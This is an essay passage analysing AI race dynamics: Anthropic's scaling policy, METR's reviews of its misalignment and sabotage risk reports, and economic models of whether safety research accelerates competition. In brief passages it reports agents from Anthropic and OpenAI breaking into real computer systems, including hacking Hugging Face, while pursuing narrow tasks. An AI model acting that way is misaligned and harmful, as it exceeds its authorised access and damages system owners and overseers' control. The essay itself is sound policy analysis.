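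Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the unconditional commitments include keeping strong protections against the use of Anthropic's models for chemical and biological weapons.

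The policy still contains a promise to pause under certain conditions:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
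| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

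The policy in the first row of the table applies the safety-budget argument, because Anthropic would use its lead to be cautious for as long as it had one. But by late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the top, which makes it hard to get "clear evidence" of a lead. A large capability gain could put Anthropic far enough ahead for the promise to take effect, but a smaller one would leave it racing with no obligation to delay.

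### METR's reviews

An outside review offers some evidence about how well Anthropic has used its position. In August 2026 the company published a report arguing that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misaligned models was low, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

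The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but did neither.

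This poses a problem for the argument for staying at the frontier. If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough harm, every more capable model weakens the reason for confidence, and safety spending has to improve protections quickly enough to compensate. METR reached a similar conclusion about automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

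Gyges doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account at all. METR discloses that its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. These are good reasons not to treat METR like a bank regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss the reviews, which criticized Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) had already said that an earlier report didn't adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research.

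### Have rivals copied Anthropic?

The best evidence for influence is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar policy in May 2024. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish similar frameworks. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of the law and played a key role in passing it, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company.

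Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because METR had been promoting the idea to several companies, and the British government had asked developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. The most widely imitated practice dates from a time when Anthropic's public models were behind GPT-4, which is some evidence against Amodei's claim that influence depends so heavily on being at the frontier. Still, rivals might have ignored a company with no serious models.

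The spread of risk reports is a similar case. In October 2025 Anthropic released a trial report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), together with an independent review by METR. That autumn, METR (2025) wrote that recent work had inspired it to extend risk assessment across the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the resulting pilot, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic probably helped by going first, but METR, which builds no frontier models, persuaded the other companies to join.

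Rivals have also shown restraint. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development after tests showed that its hacking ability had crossed a "critical" threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). X-Risk Daily also reported that OpenAI said less than two weeks later that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, because one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face. That embarrassing accident explains the slowdown better than Anthropic's example does. The pause fits Amodei's theory more closely, since OpenAI acted on a threshold in the kind of framework that Anthropic had helped make normal.

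A developer's example can also lower standards. After the February rewrite, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some of them asked why any other company should promise to pause if Anthropic wouldn't. Influence on law can likewise help or harm safety. In 2026 Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden much state AI regulation, and Mowshowitz thought passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

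### Did Anthropic quicken the race?

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has listed evidence that Anthropic behaves like any other company in a race. His list includes Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", its deals for $500 billion of computing power, and its in-house chip design team. It also includes heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, with Claude now leading 26% of development tasks.

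Amodei calls the spending ordinary business that predates his September call for the industry to slow down, and says that some other items on the list could have been handled better. He answers with a list of costly choices Anthropic made for safety:

- It blocks biological questions aggressively, which also costs it legitimate business.
- It delayed its Mythos model.
- It supported export controls on chips and refused to sell to companies based in China.
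- It clashed with the US Department of War, and the government labeled it a supply-chain risk, a step that bars federal contractors from using its products.

These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic cares about more than profit. They don't show that its presence lowered total risk, because a company can make such sacrifices and still speed up the race.

Measuring that effect would require knowing what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders came from OpenAI, and some of them might have stayed there and done similar work. OpenAI and Google would still have competed. But a third company near the top gives the other two another reason to hurry, and by 2023 some observers already thought OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding each other up. Anthropic has since made the $500 billion of compute deals on Calvin's list, so its effect is probably no longer small.

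The company has also created some danger directly. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models being tested without their usual safeguards broke into real computer systems. It first told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but later withdrew that statement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to weak operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

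### Success can change the developer

The safety-budget argument assumes that a developer's priorities stay the same as it grows. A company at the frontier needs tens of billions of dollars a year, and its investors expect a return. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. If commercial success makes a company value capability progress more, V in the earlier formula rises, and the safety budget can shrink even as the company's resources grow.

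Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy is the obvious example. Anthropic says it changed the policy because it had expected others to adopt similar limits and they were not doing so. Critics say it abandoned a promise when the promise became hard to keep. Either way, Anthropic now makes no firm promise to stop when careless rivals are close behind, which is when the old policy would have been most useful.

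Under the policy, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose the same risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve. This makes the decision harder to take casually, but both bodies can still approve it.

Redwood Research also warns that its model does not hold when a developer adopts safety measures to satisfy people whose beliefs differ from the safety researcher's, such as regulators, poorly informed staff or the public. The developer then chooses the least burdensome measures those people will accept. More capability might give it more resources for reassuring them but no more for safety. Redwood Research thinks this case is plausibly more important than the one where the model holds, and has become more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

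### When a subsidy backfires

Even a developer that stays careful may not make the world safer by getting ahead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine what happens when one competitor gets cheaper computing power, which is much like a capability gain that its rivals can't use. In their model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety:

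performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it performs better, so a high θ means a high alignment tax. A developer with safety level s avoids disaster with probability s/(1 + s), and a disaster hurts everyone.

A gain that reaches every developer can raise or lower safety. If identical developers all double both kinds of compute, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, safety rises by about 19% if θ is 0.5 and falls by about 16% if θ is 1.5. Cheaper computing power for everyone therefore improves safety only if α is greater than θβ, meaning that safety keeps up with performance.

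In the model, a large enough subsidy for a single developer can always make the world safer. The other developers then have almost no chance of winning, so the favored one can stop worrying about performance and spend on safety. Smaller subsidies often do harm, because the other developers fall behind and cut corners to catch up, and the favored developer may not become careful enough to compensate.

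The answer depends heavily on whether every developer can cause a disaster or only the one that wins the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful and a careless company each have a 10% chance of causing one. A subsidy lowers the careful company's risk to 5%, but its rival takes more chances, and the rival's risk rises to 16%. If either company can cause a disaster, the probability of avoiding one falls from 81% to about 80% (0.95 × 0.84). If only the winner can cause one, and the careful company now wins 70% of the time, the probability of avoiding one rises from 90% to about 92%.

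Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the more careful developer is better than subsidizing its rival when only the winner can cause a disaster and the two have very different beliefs about how hard safety is. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidizing the careful developer often lowers safety. When the careful developer is the one that expects a disaster to be worse, subsidizing the careless developer is better under many assumptions, because a lead reduces its temptation to cut corners, while the careful one won't cut many corners even when it is behind.

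These results come from solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so they are regular patterns rather than proofs. The developers in the model care about safety only because a disaster would spoil their winnings or harm them in some other way, and a developer that cared purely about safety would behave differently. Cheap computing power can go directly into safety work, but a technique that improves only performance can't, so a capability side effect may be less helpful than the subsidy in the model.

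The 2026 incidents suggest that more than one company can do serious damage, since agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems. If more than one company could also cause a catastrophe, the less favorable version of the model applies. Anthropic is also probably not much more careful than OpenAI or Google now, since all three have comparable frameworks and Anthropic won't promise to pause alone. This creates a tension in Amodei's strategy, because there is less reason to want Anthropic in particular to win as it persuades its rivals to be careful.

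### When only careful companies pay

A different objection concerns safety research that makes AI slower or more expensive to build. If no law requires the precautions it recommends, careful companies adopt them and reckless ones don't. The careful companies fall behind, attract less investment and have weaker models to help with their next round of research. Each new precaution then makes it more likely that a reckless company leads when AI becomes dangerous. People who make this argument mostly want more work on regulation, so that every company has to take the same precautions.

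The argument's least certain claim is that careful companies will fall behind. Anthropic accepted several burdensome precautions and was still among the leaders in late 2026. Customers may prefer a company they trust, and researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work there. But Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause even if others didn't, which would have been the most burdensome precaution, so its success doesn't show that a company could have kept that commitment and stayed among the leaders.

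If the objection is right, it favors safety techniques that also raise performance, which have a negative alignment tax. A careful company that takes a precaution that slows development by 5% loses about 18 days of progress a year relative to a rival that ignores it. A technique that makes models both safer and 5% faster to develop leaves no such gap, because the reckless company wants it too, but then both companies reach dangerous AI sooner.

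Hendrycks and Mazeika advise minimizing capability side effects. Followed strictly, this advice has the serious problem of removing a reckless company's commercial reason to adopt a safety method. The advice still looks sensible where the law can make everyone comply, since pure safety methods don't speed up AI progress and no company gains by skipping them. Without such a law, a method with a modest side effect may protect people from more of the companies that endanger them.

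The advantage disappears if a company can get the performance without the safety, as DeepSeek did when it chose outcome rewards over process supervision. A safety team that wants reckless companies to adopt its method should therefore test whether the model performs just as well without the part that makes it safer. If it does, the side effect helps every developer, but only the careful ones will keep that part.

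## Do capability gains make developers race harder and take more risk?

A safety method may leave AI as dangerous as before, even if every developer adopts it and keeps the part that makes systems safer. Developers may respond to the added safety by building more powerful systems, releasing them sooner and giving them more freedom, which is called risk compensation. RLHF may have had this effect. It made chatbots less likely to insult customers or make things up, so companies could release them to the public with less worry.

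### Why a safer method can leave risk unchanged

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes an imaginary breakthrough that lets every company align many of its AI systems with little loss of performance. Several years later in this scenario, the systems in use are just as risky as before. Robert Trager and four colleagues built a model of how this could happen in 2022, and Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager, turned it into an interactive tool. Seat belts and bicycle helmets also encourage some extra risk-taking, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit. AI companies have a stronger reason to take the extra risk, because a company that turns down better performance may lose to a rival.

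A simple illustration shows how compensation could cancel a safety gain completely. A developer chooses its system's performance, p. The chance of disaster is ap², where a is how dangerous AI is at a given level of performance. The developer earns p if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, so its expected profit is

p(1 − ap²)

The developer's expected payoff is highest where 1 − 3ap² = 0, so the developer accepts a risk of disaster, ap², of one in three whatever the value of a. If safety researchers halve a from 1 to 0.5, the developer raises p from 0.58 to 0.82, and the risk stays the same.

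The result changes if the developer can't raise performance that far. If nobody knows how to build a system with p above 0.7, cutting a in half lowers the risk to about 25% (0.5 × 0.7²). In Trager and his colleagues' model, too, safety improvements always reduce risk once developers have pushed performance as far as they can.

Their model leaves out safety research that also raises the ceiling on performance, as Modeling Cooperation acknowledges in a footnote. A capability side effect can do exactly that. In the illustration, a modest rise in the ceiling takes back most of the safety gain:

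| Danger (a) | Ceiling on performance | Performance chosen | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 33% |

For a developer already at the ceiling, risk is *a* times the ceiling squared. If a method raises the ceiling by 5%, risk goes up unless the method also makes AI at least 9% less dangerous at each level of performance (1 − 1/1.05² ≈ 0.09). Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in this situation, but probably less than among developers far from the ceiling.

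Careful developers can compensate even more than reckless ones. Suppose a developer would lose an extra 1 in a disaster, on top of its lost profit, perhaps because it cares about the victims. With a at 1, it chooses a performance of 0.33 and accepts an 11% risk. If a safety method lowers a to 0.5, the developer chooses 0.55 and accepts a 15% risk, so the method has made a disaster more likely. The extra loss restrains the developer less because it stays the same while the possible profit grows.

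In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about rival states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar reversal. Safety improvements could raise total risk until the technology was safe enough, after which further improvements always lowered it. Modeling Cooperation thinks an increase in risk is highly unlikely in practice. In its model, risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. The illustration also relies on the first assumption, since it halves the danger at every level. A real method might work well on today's models and poorly on much stronger ones, which would give a developer less reason to push ahead.

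If this account is right, a small safety improvement may do the most good when reckless developers use it. They are already building the most powerful systems they can, so they have less room than careful developers to increase performance.

### How much rivalry adds

A developer in the illustration takes risks even without competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the standard account of how competitors add to the risk. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a draft that builds on that work, explains the set-up. Each team has some capability x and chooses a level of safety s. The team with the highest x − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team with a capability of 1.0 therefore loses to a rival with 0.8 if its safety level is more than 0.2 above the rival's. *Racing to the Precipice* found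 that extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger.

This explains the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the effect with a model of the takeoff period, meaning the time between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them. Going slower gives safety researchers time to learn, which makes every later stage less dangerous.

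A company in the model gives up a month only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough. With N companies, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a company values money that comes a month later. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of what the whole industry stands to gain. For three companies, Gan's values give:

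| Reason to hurry | Formula | Hazard reduction required for a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Profits come sooner | r | 0.25% |
| Most of the added danger falls on rivals | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| A lead improves the odds of winning the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |
| Total for a racing company | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | about 8.3% |

A rule that sets the same research share for every company removes the last two reasons. No company gains on another if all slow down together, and the industry as a whole bears all the danger it creates. The companies would then accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of only 0.25%.

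| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger it adds, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

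Removing either the contest for the prize or companies' undercounting of the danger greatly slows the race, so neither explains it alone. They reinforce each other because a company that counts only a third of the danger will take three times as much of it for the same commercial gain. The share attributed to the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, it is about 65% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule.

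The race speeds up as more companies join. In the same calibration, two companies would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three would devote 50%, and four would devote 95%, the most the model allows. This assumes that each new company brings its own computing power and that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each new company adds its own danger instead, the companies may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

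Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed. If there are enough companies, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

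### What Gan assumed

The 18 months, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ to produce that share. The speed of the race is therefore an input, and the result of 69 months under a common rule depends on these inputs and on an assumed rate of safety learning.

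The results depend heavily on the assumed risk. Surveys of AI researchers usually give a median probability of catastrophe of 5–10%, though not specifically for a takeoff at full speed. If Gan lowers the probability at full speed to 25%, a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest accounts for 44% of the difference on average. Below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because companies would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize.

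Gan's common rule is the best one for the companies but not necessarily for everyone else, because the calculation leaves out what customers gain from AI and what the public loses in a catastrophe. The 69 months are therefore a poor guide to how long a government should make companies wait. The more useful result is that a company facing rivals may hurry far more than you would expect from its own interest in survival.

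### One company's restraint and the White House Accord

One company slowing down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. The restrained company would also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise probably wouldn't last.

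Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reach a more hopeful conclusion. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Gan finds that rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. At the values he chose, a small slowdown by one company has almost no effect on its rivals, but they would speed up if the prize were smaller and slow down if it were larger. Anthropic's restraint with Claude in 2022 and its later retreat from a promise to pause are a real case, but OpenAI had its own reasons for releasing ChatGPT when it did.

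On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

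The accord places no limit on how fast companies develop AI and sets no penalties. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, since each company still gains just as much from going faster. The accord could lower risk by making companies do more safety work. But if every company raised safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing companies would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if companies did the same safety work under a common rule.

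More productive safety research has a similar effect. Suppose each month of safety research becomes 25% more productive. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the safety gain. This risk compensation is much weaker than in the illustration, where the developer's response cancelled the whole gain. In this model, better safety research keeps most of its value even when companies are racing hard.

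### When companies can slow down together

In Gan's model, companies choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time and respond to each other. The safety threshold in this model is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a steady speed g, while each company can advance at any speed from 0 to 1. If either company goes beyond the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold does.

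Whether the companies pace or race depends on the hazard beyond the threshold. Let α be how strongly a company's own capability raises its profits and β how strongly its rival's capability lowers them. Then:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, because each would gain by abandoning a shared slow pace.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
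- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and racing regardless of what the rival does no longer pays.

Safety research can therefore change the companies' behavior in opposite directions. If it raises the threshold faster, racing ahead gains a company less. If it makes AI less dangerous beyond the threshold, racing costs less. A capability side effect adds another change, since it raises the companies' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1, but replacing the 1 in the formulas with a higher number shows what would happen. In this illustration, α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is constant beyond the threshold:

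| Change | Hazard | Only racing below | Only pacing above | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (g is 0.5, top speed is 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Either |
| Safety progress rises to 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Pacing |
| Safety progress rises to 0.6 and top speed to 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Either |
| Hazard beyond the threshold falls by half | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |

The companies' incentives depend on the difference between top speed and the speed of safety progress. A project that raises both by 0.1 leaves the incentives unchanged, and one that raises top speed more than safety progress makes pacing harder. This is a stricter test than asking whether safety improved by a larger percentage than capability. If safety progress is half as fast as top speed, a project that raises safety progress by 10% and top speed by 6% still widens the difference.

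Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Companies often use new AI systems internally for some time before releasing them. In the model, a company can race unseen during this delay and build a lead that its rival can't erase once it finds out. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. A safety team that keeps its capability gain private avoids helping competitors but may make its company's progress harder to see.

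### What people did in a simulated race

These models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how 172 pairs of participants behaved in a similar situation. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it.

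A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, would affect their choices, but found no significant effect.

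A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had done so in the previous round, with odds roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest versions of the analysis. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but this effect was much less consistent. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and it depended on what the player had done in the previous round. None of these patterns was part of the original predictions, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

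The failed prediction is also a test of risk compensation. If players had compensated fully, those facing a maximum risk of 60% would have chosen Unsafe more often than those facing 90%. They didn't do so to any measurable extent, so a lower maximum meant less risk for them, which is encouraging for safety research. But the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and the public. Every group in the experiment faced the same competition, so the study can't show that competition itself made people more reckless. Executives with billions of dollars at stake may also respond to risk differently.

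### Gains that everyone shares

A published method that improves every company's models equally doesn't change who is ahead. In Gan's model, a company's odds of winning depend only on the differences between the companies' arrival dates, so if all of them arrive a month earlier, nobody gains an advantage. The harm comes from having less time for safety research, unless researchers learn enough about safety from the method to make up for it.

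A shorter takeoff can also make companies race harder. Gan recalculated the model for different takeoff lengths, with the reward for a head start held constant. Racing companies spent 37% of their computing power on capability research if takeoff at the standard pace would last 24 months, 50% if 18 months and 95% if 12 months. A shorter takeoff has the same total danger in fewer months, so a company that hurries through the dangerous stages spends less time exposed to them, and delay is worth less.

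These changes are large compared with the effect of a single method. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a method that makes everyone's capability research 5% more productive would shorten an 18-month takeoff by about half a month.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors suggest that a capability gain shared by every company could sometimes reduce risk. If every company's researchers become more productive, each company in effect has more resources. In their model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, some of those resources may go to safety and lower the risk, but when there are too many, the extra resources raise it. This resembles the argument that better techniques enlarge a careful company's safety budget, except that here the whole industry gets them.

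Shared capability gains seldom help every developer equally. A leading company may already know a published method, in which case publication mainly helps the companies behind it. Stafford and his co-authors find that whether a weaker rival's catching up raises or lowers risk depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the weaker one is. Risk rises if hostility is moderate or if the weaker rival was too far behind to have much chance of winning. Risk falls if the rivals are bitter enemies and the weaker one is already capable enough to gamble on winning, because catching up means it no longer has to cut corners on safety to compete. The model is about states, so it may describe the United States and China better than OpenAI and Anthropic.

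If every company instead published all of its capability findings immediately, Gan calculates that companies would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. No company could get ahead by moving faster. Each company's research would also advance every other company's models, so each would have to consider all the danger its own work added.

In practice, a company might delay publishing to keep a head start, or do some of its research in secret. Foreign rivals could also read whatever it published. Releasing the capability side effects of safety research while companies keep the rest of their research private is far from this ideal. It speeds everyone up but leaves them with almost as much reason to race.

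### Gains that one company keeps

A private gain changes who is ahead, and the models differ on how that affects the race. In Gan's calibration, a company with a 12-month lead over two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. The same formulas imply that such a lead would calm the race slightly, because the contest gives the leader about 16% less reason to hurry than if all three were level, and each rival about 6% less. But Gan warns that companies might behave differently if they can see and react to each other's leads.

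The experiment tentatively suggests the opposite, since players who fell behind took more risks. Stafford and his co-authors also worry most about a capable rival that is somewhat behind, because it can still win, but only by cutting corners. This may push the leader to take more risks too. The safest private gain is therefore probably either so small that rivals hardly notice it or so large that they give up. A medium-sized gain is more likely to provoke them into taking risks.

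Rivals also must know about a lead to react to it. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because teams that discover they are close may take fewer precautions to gain a small edge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that this result depends on the unrealistic assumptions that the more capable team always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

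They add a measure of how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably greater capability leads to victory. If luck matters enough, no company cuts corners on safety, whatever the companies know about each other. In moderately decisive races, secrecy about capabilities is more dangerous than openness, partly because a company may wrongly believe it is behind and rush. Openness is more dangerous only in highly decisive races. The risk is higher if the losers can also cause disasters, because each company has less reason to work on safety that mostly benefits others.

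A company can therefore tell its rivals how capable its models are without revealing how it made them that capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues think early development is unpredictable. If AI progress is that unpredictable, publishing test results should reduce the danger from a private capability gain.

 If a small lead nearly guarantees victory, the same results could tell rivals that they are close enough to win by cutting corners.

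### Why small gains are hard to judge

The models mostly compare large changes, such as halving the danger of AI or making safety research 25% more productive. A typical safety paper has a far smaller effect. In the illustration at the start of this section, the developer fully offsets improvements of any size. If a falls by 1%, the developer raises performance by about 0.5% and the risk stays at one in three. A real company is unlikely to adjust that finely, because it sets release dates and computing budgets around customers, investors and chip deliveries. It may not react to a 1% improvement at all.

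In that case the paper's full safety benefit remains. But a company might ignore twenty small improvements and then respond to all of them at once, when its managers conclude that a new kind of product has become safe enough to sell. Each paper would have contributed to that decision, though none would have caused it alone. The formal models and the experiment cannot show which of these happens, because nobody has measured how AI companies change their plans after a safety improvement.

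The race models also treat safety as a single number. A safety method may make AI systems less likely to deceive their users without making them less likely to help with a cyberattack. If a company responds by relaxing all its precautions, the danger from cyberattacks rises. The race models' predictions are more accurate if the company relaxes only its precautions against deception.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own, and recommend checking its assumptions against real races. For a safety team, the most useful check is probably whether the companies likely to adopt its method are holding back a more powerful product because of the problem the method solves. If they are, the team should expect them to use much of the safety gain to release that product. If something else, such as a chip shortage, is holding them back, more of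 the gain should remain.
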